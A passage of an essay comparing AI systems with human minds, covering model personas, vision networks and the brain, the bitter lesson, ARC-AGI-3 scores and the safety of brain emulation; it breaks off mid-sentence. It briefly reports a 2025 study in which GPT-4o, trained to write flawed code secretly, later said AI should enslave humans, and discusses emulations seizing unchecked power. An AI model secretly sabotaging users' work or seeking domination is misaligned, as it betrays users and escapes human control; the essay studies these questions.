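Chatbots also seem to have personalities. Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes Claude telling employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The paper proposes that, to predict text, a model has to learn to imitate the many people and fictional characters who appear in it. Later training picks out and refines one character, the Assistant. On this account, people who talk to Claude are talking to something like a character in a story, and such a character would naturally keep some human habits.

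The idea that training teaches a model what kind of character it is playing would explain a puzzling experiment from 2025. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not tell the user about them. The model then sometimes said, in conversations unrelated to code, that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a class on security, although the code was the same. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's code is probably malicious, whereas someone who writes bad code for a class is being helpful.

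Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. Anthropic has found patterns of activity, which it calls persona vectors, that control a model's character traits. For example, researchers can make a model flatter users more by adding the matching pattern to its activity.

One difficulty is that "selection" implies that a suitable character already existed. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2025 that the Assistant began as a barely defined role, because the text that early models learned from described no such chatbots. The selection account is also hard to refute, because if a model can imitate almost anyone, some character can be found to explain almost any behaviour. To be useful, the account has to predict what a particular kind of training will do.

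Other evidence suggests that the characters are shallower than a person's. In 2025 Pengrui Han and colleagues found that language models' answers to personality questionnaires did not reliably predict how the models behaved in tests. Telling a model to adopt a persona changed its answers much more than its actions. Questionnaires predict people's behaviour imperfectly too, but a person's traits usually show in more than what they say about themselves. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and whether anything outside that character has aims of its own.

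### Where the resemblance comes from

AI systems might resemble people because they learn from data that people produced, because they do the same tasks, or because any capable learner ends up with certain features. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need systems to which one applies but not the others.

The blazer clearly comes from human data, since no general principle of learning would give a machine opinions about clothing. AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, has no persona, but it did develop many human chess concepts. It can't have copied these from people, so they must come from the game itself or from general features of learning.

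In vision, the resemblance seems to come mainly from the images a network learns from. In 2024 Colin Conwell and colleagues compared how well 224 vision models predicted human brain scans. Models with very different designs and training tasks scored about the same, while changing the set of training images made the largest difference. Images are a different kind of shared data from human writing. A photograph of a forest mostly records the forest, so a network that learns from it resembles people partly because both have learned from the same world. In 2025 Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner found that the features that differently built vision networks share are also the ones that best match the human brain, so quirks of one design are unlikely to explain the match.

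The workspace is harder to explain. Gurnee and colleagues found it in a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant, so assistant training did not create it. They suspect that learning systems converge on a workspace because it lets one part of the network store an intermediate result where many others can use it. But the model had learned from human writing, which consists of things people could put into words. That might be how it picked up the division between what people can report and what they can't.

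They suggest testing whether models that can generate images develop a visual part of the workspace. If those models do, the form of the workspace probably depends on what a system has to produce. A more decisive test would be to look for a workspace in a network that has never learned from human language, using a method that doesn't depend on words. If such a network had one, human writing could not be the cause.

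The answer also affects how long the resemblance will last. Similarities that come from imitating human text could fade as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards results regardless of how a system achieves them, but similarities that any capable learner would develop should persist.

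## Does an AI system have to resemble a human mind to be capable?

People who say that AI should resemble the human mind may mean that resemblance is necessary (no system could be capable without it), sufficient (any system with enough of it would be capable), or helpful (copying people is a quicker or cheaper way to build a capable system). Only the claim that it is necessary contradicts step 4 of the argument, that capability does not require human-like cognition.

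Resembling a human mind is sufficient for capability only in a fairly trivial sense, since a perfect emulation of a person would be as capable as that person and no more. Partial resemblance guarantees much less. Centaur predicts people's choices in gambling tasks, including their bad ones, and GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test by posing as a teenager who knew very little.

### What birds and aircraft share

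Aircraft fly without feathers, but they obey the same aerodynamics as birds. In level flight, both have to move fast enough for the lift from their wings to equal their weight:

v = √(2W / (ρ × S × C))

Here W is the weight, S is the wing area, ρ is the density of the air (about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre near the ground), and C depends on the shape and angle of the wing. If C is 0.6, an albatross that weighs 85 newtons and has 0.6 square metres of wing must fly at about 20 metres a second. A Boeing 747 that weighs 3.5 million newtons and has 511 square metres of wing must fly at about 138 metres a second.

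Copying birds also helped for a while. Wilbur Wright noticed that birds regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the Wright brothers' aircraft twisted its wings too. Later designers replaced the twisting with hinged flaps, but every winged aircraft built so far has still needed lift.

Any capable system may have to share some features of human thought, just as birds and aircraft both need lift. A good candidate is a model of the world. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings if it keeps making good decisions when those surroundings change in many different ways. An agent that has learned only that storms follow a falling barometer will take an umbrella on a sunny day if someone pushes the needle down by hand. To decide correctly both then and when a storm is coming,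 it has to distinguish what causes storms from what merely accompanies them. A related proof in 2025 showed that if an agent can reach many different goals, each requiring several steps, anyone who observed enough of its choices could work out how it expects its environment to behave.

These proofs concern idealised agents and environments. They also do not specify how an agent stores or learns its model, so a brain and a transformer could both meet the requirement while having little else in common.

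### The case for copying people

Brenden Lake and colleagues made the best-known case for human-like AI in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They argued that neural networks were good at recognising patterns but lacked abilities that people have from an early age. Infants have an intuitive physics, expecting objects to keep existing when out of sight and not to pass through one another. People explain events by their causes. They also learn to learn, using what they learned in one task to master the next faster.

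"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" gives the example of Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A DeepMind network practiced for about 924 hours and scored less than 10% as much as a human player who had practiced for two. People can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas the network would have needed more training.

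Later programs closed the gap in scores. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, but only after even more practice. A year later EfficientZero achieved a median score above the human one after two hours of play in each of 26 games. It did this by learning a model of each game and using it to plan ahead. So the games didn't require human-like learning, although a model of how each game worked made learning much faster. Lake and colleagues had left open whether engineers should build such abilities in or let networks acquire them, and since then networks have mostly acquired them.

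In 2023, Anthony Zador and 26 colleagues argued instead that AI should learn from animals, because people share with other species most of their abilities to perceive and move, which evolution has refined over hundreds of millions of years. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver might have to build a dam or an artificial squirrel might have to jump between trees. In their view, language and reasoning are recent additions to these older skills, which machines still lacked.

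Zador and colleagues could point to several ideas that AI has already borrowed from neuroscience. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts based the first artificial neurons on real ones in 1943. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges in one small part of the scene. Their finding inspired Kunihiko Fukushima's layered vision network of 1980, a forerunner of the convolutional networks that later dominated image recognition. Reinforcement learning grew partly out of experiments on how animals learn from reward. However, most of these borrowed ideas are decades old. Attention, the operation at the centre of today's language models, came from engineers trying to improve machine translation, and it has little in common with human attention beyond the name.

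Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks and was one of Zador's co-authors, still thinks current AI lacks something essential. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company based on this view. He argues that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence, because text leaves out most of what infants and animals learn by watching the world. He wants systems to learn from video and other sensory data by predicting an abstract description of what will happen next, and then to plan with those predictions. This would change what systems learn and how they use it, without requiring artificial neurons to be more like real ones.

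### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, drew the opposite conclusion from the history of AI in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers had tried to build systems that solved problems the way they thought people did. This helped at first, but then progress stalled. Each time, a more general method overtook theirs by using the growing supply of cheap computation. Sutton wrote that two methods, search and learning, keep improving as computation grows. He called the lesson bitter because researchers had put so much effort into building in knowledge that turned out not to matter.

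A later experiment on vision fits his account closely. A convolutional network has a built-in assumption, borrowed indirectly from the visual cortex, that nearby parts of an image belong together. In 2020 a Google team tried a transformer with much less of this built in. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks when both were trained on about a million images. It did better when they were trained on 300 million, because the built-in assumption had made up for a shortage of data and was no longer useful once there was enough.

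The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in 2019 that AI still depends on human ingenuity. People design the networks, choose the training data and pay for the computers. This is true, but it doesn't show that machines must resemble humans, because people can use a great deal of ingenuity to build a system that works nothing like a person.

AlphaZero is the purest example of what Sutton had in mind. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess and no human games. For each position, its network produces a probability for every possible move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v. A search then explores likely continuations and arrives at better probabilities, π. The program plays the whole game this way against itself, which gives a result, z, and training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to minimise

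(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c|θ|²

The first term makes the network better at predicting who will win. The second makes the moves it favors before searching more like those it chooses after searching, so the next search starts from better guesses. The third discourages large weights. AlphaZero began with random moves and overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours on thousands of Google's chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost six.

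In an experiment with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind trained one network on the games of expert Go players and an identical one only on self-play. The network trained on human games was better at predicting a professional's next move, but within 24 hours of training the self-play network could beat it. In Go, then, a system can play better than another while resembling expert players less.

Go and chess suit this method unusually well because a program can generate any amount of practice and the rules determine who won. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training. Someone who played ten games a day for 40 years would play about 146,000. There is no comparable way to practise running a company or raising a child.

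Robotics should be a harder test for Sutton's view, since it depends on the physical skills that Zador and colleagues stressed. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its general-purpose model Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives 27.6% for the previous version. The company says the new model beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's Alex Albert as saying that robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too". That prediction is premature, because the score is the company's own and the robot was simulated. Anthropic's video does show real robots, but one of their tasks, unscrewing a bottle cap, requires far slower reactions than a squirrel's jump between trees.

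### Vision models and the primate brain

Vision offers the most direct test of whether networks have to become more like brains to get better, because researchers can measure both accuracy and resemblance to the brain in the same networks. During the 2010s the two rose together. Networks that recognised more of the photographs in ImageNet also better predicted the activity of neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex, the part of the brain most closely involved in recognising objects. If the trend had continued, it might have seemed that networks must resemble brains to see well.

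In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that the link between a network's accuracy and its resemblance to primate vision weakened once networks classified more than about 70% of ImageNet correctly. In 2022 Thomas Fel and colleagues compared the parts of an image that people marked as important for recognising the object in it with the parts that most affected each network's answer. Across 84 networks, the most accurate ones relied on parts increasingly different from those that people marked. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reported the same kind of trade-off between accuracy and the match with neurons in the inferotemporal cortex. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared networks on three benchmarks. As accuracy reached or passed the human level, the match with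 primate vision stopped improving, and in some cases it got worse.

Linsley and colleagues suggest that the networks have found visual strategies that primates do not use. If so, networks can become more accurate without becoming more like primate vision, at least on this task. The task may partly explain the result, because about 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds, and a network that has to tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier may need details that a monkey has no reason to notice.

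The result also depends on what researchers measure. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* acknowledges that larger networks have become more human-like in many behavioural experiments. In tests with pictures such as a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin, people go by the shape 96% of the time, while most older networks did so only 20% to 30% of the time. A Google network with 22 billion weights reached 87% in 2023. A network's answers to such pictures can therefore become more like people's while its internal activity becomes less like a monkey's.

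Resemblance could still help. When Fel and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts of an image that people had marked, the networks became more human-like and more accurate. In 2023 Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths compared how well 491 vision models learned new categories from a few examples. The models whose representations were most like people's and those whose representations were least like people's both did well, while those in between did worst. This is roughly what one would expect if human likeness is one of multiple good ways to learn quickly.

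### Unfamiliar games

A defender of human-like cognition could reply that ImageNet and chess are familiar tasks, which a network can practise millions of times. Human thinking might be necessary only when a task is new. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, designs puzzles to test the ability to solve new tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes each version of the puzzles as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

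The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal and reach it. People have solved every game. The best leading AI model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

The human and AI results are on different scales, though. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a system's score for each level it completes is

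(actions the human needed / actions the AI needed)²

The human here is a better than average first-time player. If the human needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI scores 25%, and if it needed 100, it scores 1%. An AI can therefore have some success and still score low, but the early models did play badly. *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, published by The Decoder, describes the foundation's study of 160 runs by two models from spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth move that one action turns a container and another pours paint, but it never inferred that it had to turn the container first and then pour to copy the picture on the screen. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout. These are failures of the kind Lake and colleagues had described, because the models identified effects without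 inferring how the game worked.

By September this had changed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new model two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each screen, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its earlier reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses the record when it gets too long.

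Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, stresses that the second setup was OpenAI's and that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after launch. The lower score is the fair one for comparing companies, since every model gets the same harness. The higher score is more relevant to whether a machine needs human-like cognition to master something new. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that Chollet accepts settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for these games. Human players remember what they were thinking a move ago, so letting a model keep its reasoning from the previous move hardly gives it an unfair advantage.

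Newer models have done better still. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports results that the foundation released on 4 December, including the Standard scores below. The higher score for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's own list, which does not include the harness's name.

| Model | Standard harness | With saved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
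| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |

These systems play only partly as humans do. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. A small language model from Tufa Labs that writes and runs Python programs as it plays won a mid-year prize for open-source systems. Few people would approach a puzzle game by writing programs. But all these systems work out the rules behind what they see, as Richens and Everitt's proof would lead one to expect.

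Some of the improvement may come from practice on similar games, even though the games in the ARC test were new to the models. Anthropic knew the test's format while developing Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. When one of these games combined rules in an unusual way, Opus 5 scored below the older model. The ARC score also counts only moves, not the thinking between them, which helped bring the cost of the 99.9% run to nearly $19,000.

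With those reservations, ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence against the claim that novel tasks require human-like learning. A language model's weights stay fixed, so it can learn a game only by adding to the text and reasoning it can refer back to, whereas people's synapses also change.

Copying human thought was cheap on the older ARC-AGI-2, a set of static puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program without neural networks, based on principles from cognitive science. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural network that had won in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, compared with the network's winning score of 24.03%. The 2026 winner scored much higher, at 91.25%.

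### Dependence on human writing

Every language model in the table learned from an enormous amount of human writing. A critic could therefore accept that these systems don't work like brains and still argue that their capability comes from people.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tested part of this idea with R1-Zero in January 2025. Companies had often taught models to reason by showing them worked solutions. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero none. It started from a model that had only learned to predict text, set it problems with answers that a program could check, and rewarded correct answers. For each problem the model wrote a group of solutions, and each solution i received the score

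A_i = (r_i − average of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is the reward. If one solution in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct one scores about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the correct solution more likely and those in the others less likely. On AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model learned to write longer solutions and to go back over its own steps. It also mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek began the training of a second model, R1, with several thousand readable examples.

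R1-Zero shows that a model can become much better at reasoning without anyone demonstrating each step. It does not show that a model can do without human reasoning altogether, because its starting model had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which must have included many worked solutions. Later in 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that, with enough attempts at each problem, models solved more problems before this kind of reward-based training than after it. In their experiments, the training mostly made the models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally.

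This dependence doesn't limit models to what people have already worked out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem that had been open for decades. But the dependence does make language models a less clear example for step 4. They may have picked up human ways of thinking along with the facts, as the evidence of a workspace in Claude suggests, so some of their ability could depend on human-like cognition.

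AlphaZero avoids this problem because it never saw a human game. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, also avoids it. Scientists measured the roughly 170,000 structures it learned from, but those data describe molecules rather than human thought. Small networks have also done fairly well on ARC puzzles without training on text. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes one with 75 million weights that trained only on the puzzles. The same network solved about 17% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which the leading language models score over 90%.

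All of these systems are narrow, and every AI system that can do many kinds of intellectual work has learned from human writing. Step 4 is therefore proved for particular capabilities, including some at which no person can compete, but the evidence for general capability is weaker. Sutton considers language models a poor illustration of his lesson because they depend so heavily on human writing. In 2025 he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, predicted that the next advances would come from systems that learn mainly from their own experience. If such a system becomes as versatile as a language model, the question will be much easier to answer.

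People also depend on what other people have produced. Someone who grew up without language, schools or books would not discover calculus, however good their brain was. Much of any person's ability comes from learning what earlier people wrote down, so a machine that learns this way can still be capable in its own right.

### What brains still do better

One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes Fable 5.2 as almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. That comparison leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. It also ignores the resources a system needs to learn and run, where brains still have large advantages.

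People learn language from far fewer words than a model does, as the BabyLM results confirm, and most can learn to drive in a few dozen hours. LeCun points out that a child also receives a great deal of information through sight. He estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, which comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, as much as roughly 30 trillion tokens of text. The comparison is limited because one moment of vision is much like the next, and because people who are born blind still learn to speak and reason normally, so learning language quickly can't depend on all that visual information.

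Brains also keep learning without losing what they knew. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it quickly forgot the first, because training changed the same weights. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. In 2017 a DeepMind team reduced it with an idea from neuroscience, that synapses which store something important become harder to change. While the network learned a new task, they added a penalty to its error:

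(λ/2) × Σ F_i × (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i* is the value of a weight after the old task, F_i measures how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets how strongly to protect it. The network could then learn several Atari games one after another. Methods like this have not yet given the leading language models a memory that grows with use, so these models still depend on saved notes. That is why the choice of harness made so much difference to GPT-6 Astra.

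The brain runs on about 20 watts. In 20 years it uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours, while training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours, and later models have needed far more. Once trained, however, a model can use less energy than a brain on a short task. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in about 43 seconds, and few people could write a page on an unfamiliar subject in that time. Long tasks use much more energy because a model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning.

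## Would an emulated human be a safer form of AI?

Supporters of brain emulation hope that an emulated person would be safer than an AI built from scratch. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An accurate emulation of a decent person has that person's values.
2. Other people can understand its motives, because they are human motives.
3. People have thousands of years of experience in governing one another, and much of it would apply to an emulated person.
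4. An AI built from scratch may have unfamiliar motives, and nobody has long experience of governing one.
5. So an emulated person would be a safer form of advanced AI.

If the emulation were perfect, the first premise would be true almost by definition. If a copy responds to everything as the original person would, it will refuse the bribes she would have refused, at least at first. This holds whether or not the copy is conscious, because safety depends on what the copy does.

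### A copy that is slightly wrong

Real emulations will contain errors, and some could change what a person wants without making them less intelligent. Doctors have seen something similar in patients taking dopamine agonists, which treat Parkinson's disease by imitating dopamine. In a 2010 study of 3,090 Parkinson's patients by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, 17% of those taking these drugs had a problem with compulsive gambling, shopping, sex or eating, compared with 7% of the others. A model could meet Zanichelli and colleagues' standard for a minimal brain emulation without including dopamine.

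*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two sets of rules that an emulation needs. The first determines how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds or seconds. These rules seem fairly robust, since patients who have lost a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The second determines how neurons and synapses change over hours and days. These rules seem more delicate, because antidepressants, stress and lack of sleep all affect them. If the second set were slightly wrong, an emulation might start out much like the original person and then become less like them, as someone might change after years of taking drugs. According to the memo, a copy could easily turn out "effectively drunk or insane".

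People would notice an insane copy much more easily than one that reasoned well and remembered its childhood but had become a little more ruthless. They probably couldn't compare the copy with the original person, because the known ways of mapping a brain in enough detail involve slicing it up. The person's friends could interview the copy, but if a change took months to appear, they would have to keep interviewing it for months to notice.

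Maximilian Schons, in his Asimov Press essay, expects the first emulations to be generic rather than copies of particular people, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. If he is right, developers could not choose someone with a long record of honesty and rely on that record, which would remove much of the appeal of the first premise.

To find and correct such faults, researchers would have to run flawed emulations, and these might suffer. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) calls the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. If we apply the same principle to people, researchers would owe a confused and frightened copy the care they would owe a person in that state, and could not simply delete it and try again.

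### Understanding and governing an emulation

The second premise overstates how well people understand each other. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of about 200 studies in which people judged whether someone was lying. The participants' judgments were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers could examine an emulation more closely than a living person, because they could save its state, ask it the same question under different conditions and watch every neuron, but they can do all this with a language model too. The LessWrong memo argues that language models are easier to inspect than emulations, and that developers will have put far more work into testing them. That may be right, although Lindsey and colleagues got only a partial view of even a small language model.

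People know the general range of human motives, so someone negotiating with an emulation could reasonably assume that it disliked pain and cared about its friends. This is an advantage over a system whose goals could be almost anything, but it lasts only as long as the emulation's motives stay human.

As for the third premise, human institutions work partly because no individual is much stronger than everyone else. Thomas Hobbes observed in 1651 that the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of others. A tyrant depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse to obey, and eventually he dies. An emulation could fill those roles with copies of itself, and it would not have to die.

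People with great power and few checks on it have often behaved terribly. This history may overstate the risk from an emulation, because people who seek power may be worse than average, and the makers of an emulation could choose someone who didn't want power. But nobody has ever held the kind of power an emulated human might have, so even an excellent record in ordinary life is weak evidence of how a person would use it.

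### Copies in competition

Copying would also change whose minds the emulations came from. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson tried to forecast a society in which emulations, or "ems", do nearly all the work. In his forecast, employers copy the ems that work best, so most ems come from fewer than a thousand people. Competition between the copies pushes wages down to roughly the cost of running them. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a person, and many copies exist only long enough to finish one task. The economy doubles every month or so, and the whole era may last only a year or two by the calendar.

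In such a society, the typical values of the population could change without anyone altering a single em. Suppose that 1% of ems are willing to cut corners and that employers find them more profitable. Their number doubles every month, while the number of other ems doubles every two months. After t months, the ratio of corner-cutters to others is

(1/99) × 2^(t/2)

The corner-cutters would be in the majority after just over 13 months, even if every em kept its original values. These growth rates are invented, but the corner-cutters would eventually become the majority at any rates, as long as they multiply faster than the other ems.

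Hanson is fairly relaxed about ems. He expects them to keep many human habits, and he thinks they might respect ordinary people's property because the same laws would protect ems from one another. This is a reasonable argument for the third premise. However, an em running at a thousand times human speed could do nearly three years of planning in one of our days, so we might struggle to enforce laws against it.

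Hanson's forecast also needs emulation to be fast and cheap, and the memo's estimates suggest that early emulations would be neither. If a model updates its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, running it at N times normal speed leaves 100/N microseconds for each update. The memo assumes about 20,000 Nvidia H100 graphics processors, released in 2022. Each would simulate 4.3 million neurons and need about 11 microseconds per update. That is fast enough for five times normal speed, which allows 20 microseconds, but not for ten times, which allows 10. Hanson's thousand times would allow 0.1 microseconds, about a tenth of the time a message takes to make a round trip between processors. This limit applies to today's processors, and special hardware might avoid it. The BrainScaleS chips, developed in Heidelberg, already run small networks about a thousand times faster than biological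 neurons.

An emulation might also modify itself. One proposal for safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, is to start with a faithful emulation of someone trustworthy and gradually make it more intelligent. The memo objects that even small changes in brain chemistry alter people's personalities, and making someone much more intelligent is a far larger change. This is a serious worry, but an emulation, unlike a living person, could make one small change at a time and ask an unmodified copy of itself to judge the result.

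### The order in which technologies arrive

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) examined how emulation might become catastrophic and what policy could do about it. They concluded that the danger probably depends on the order of the research leading up to emulation. If computers are still slow when the first emulation works, its effects will be gradual and society will have time to adjust, so they thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner. With less confidence, they suggested that it may also be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. Presumably a larger group would make it harder for any one emulation to dominate.

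The safety of emulation also depends on computer security, because whoever controls a computer can decide which emulations run on it. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can protect their computers, and that openly published methods would make it safer still. If computers are easy to hijack, emulation is more likely to upset the balance of power between countries, and openness may add to the danger. They tentatively favour open research.

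The case for hurrying is only partly convincing today. Emulation would start gradually only if computing power were the last thing missing, and at present the main shortage is data about brains. Still, each emulation would need so much hardware that even if human emulation arrived in 2027, it would start slowly. The memo cites a forecast that by the end of that year the world will have computing power equal to 100 million H100s, and one per cent of that could run about 50 emulations. By the late 2040s, the same share of the world's computing power could probably run far more.

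Another reason for doubt is that emulation itself might progress abruptly, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. For example, a nearly accurate model may be useless to an employer, while the next version can do a person's job.

### Spillover

Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence* (2014), contains a different objection, which applies even if a finished emulation would be perfectly safe. The argument is that the research might produce something else first:

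1. To emulate a brain, researchers have to learn how its neurons and circuits process information.
2. They will learn some of this long before they can copy a whole person accurately.
3. AI developers can use one of the brain's methods without copying any particular brain.
4. So partial knowledge may produce a brain-inspired AI before anyone produces a faithful emulation.
5. Such an AI might learn as well as a human does but lack the particular wiring and chemistry behind a person's values.
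6. So an attempt to build a safe emulation may instead bring forward an unsafe AI.

Bostrom thought that brain-inspired AI could be less safe than either an emulation or an AI designed from scratch, because its makers might combine pieces of the brain that they only half understood. The danger would remain even if emulation came first, since people or emulations could still build other kinds of AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon similarly said that emulation is not a stable resting point, though she thought it might help people build safe AI.

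Some critics go further and argue that emulation research does more harm than good. In their view, nearly all the safety benefit comes only when a copy is accurate enough to trust, while the harm begins as soon as the research produces anything that AI developers can use. They think such a difficult project will most likely get only partway, which would bring the harm without the benefit. They doubt that secrecy would prevent this, because the project would have to avoid leaks for many years. They also expect researchers to use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain, which could make a model more capable without making it more human.

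One reply to the spillover problem is that copying a brain may not require understanding it. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg concluded that emulation research may not help AI research much. A person can photocopy a book in a language they can't read, and perhaps a team could scan and run a brain in the same way. But this reply is weaker for Zanichelli and colleagues' plan to infer a human brain's activity from its structure, because the knowledge needed for that could also help AI developers.

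The memo offers a better reply, based on how little neuroscience has contributed to AI in recent decades. Its author guesses that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million for emulation would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two suggests the money would speed up AI by 0.21% of a year, or less than a day. The critics can answer that neuroscience has contributed little because it is still at an early stage, and that it would contribute more as emulation got closer.

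Both sides have a point, but the spillover argument is weaker now than it was in 2014, when brain-inspired AI looked like a plausible route to the first powerful systems. Developers have since built such systems by another route. Emulation research could still improve them, most usefully in areas where brains do better, such as learning from little data and continuing to learn without forgetting. A project that sought the brain's learning rules would therefore carry more spillover risk than one that only mapped its wiring.

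### Whether emulation could arrive in time

An emulation can make the arrival of advanced AI safer only if it exists by then. Schons's optimistic estimate is that the first human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, but he says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. The memo predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, within 20 years and probably within five to ten. If both are right, emulation will come too late. The speed of AI progress has also made Schons less sure that emulation would help align AI with human values.

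AGI might speed up emulation, but much of the remaining work is physical. If AGI arrived tomorrow, the memo estimates that its users would still have to:

- work out how neurons change over time, which would take 3 to 12 months, partly because neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature
- scan a mouse's brain, emulate it and check its behaviour, which would take two to four months
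- scan a human brain, which would take another two to four months.

These steps mostly have to happen in order, so they add up to between 7 and 20 months, even with about $10 billion of equipment. According to the memo, the work could easily take more than a year. Meanwhile, other developers could be using AGI to build better AI.

The emulation would then cost about $40,000 an hour to run, according to the memo, mainly because the computer has to hold the state of every synapse in memory. Even if the emulation ran at five times normal speed, an hour of the person's work would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The author used Claude for many of these calculations and calls them rough. But even if the true cost were a tenth of the estimate, an emulation would still be several times more expensive than hiring the same person.

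Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI* says that emulation could improve our understanding of human nature in a way that makes it possible to align AI with human values. This is a more modest hope, since it needs only one emulation and no cheap labour. The memo's author replies that researchers can already interview and study living people, and that language models have learned a lot about human values from human writing. An emulation would allow experiments that nobody could do on a living person, but it would probably come too late to guide the design of the first AGI.

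Emulation could arrive in time if governments stopped the development of more advanced AI for long enough. The memo uses this scenario to estimate the value of funding emulation now. Suppose that emulation takes T months to develop after the ban begins, and that the ban has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. Finishing Δ months sooner matters only if the ban would have collapsed during those Δ months, and the probability of that is about

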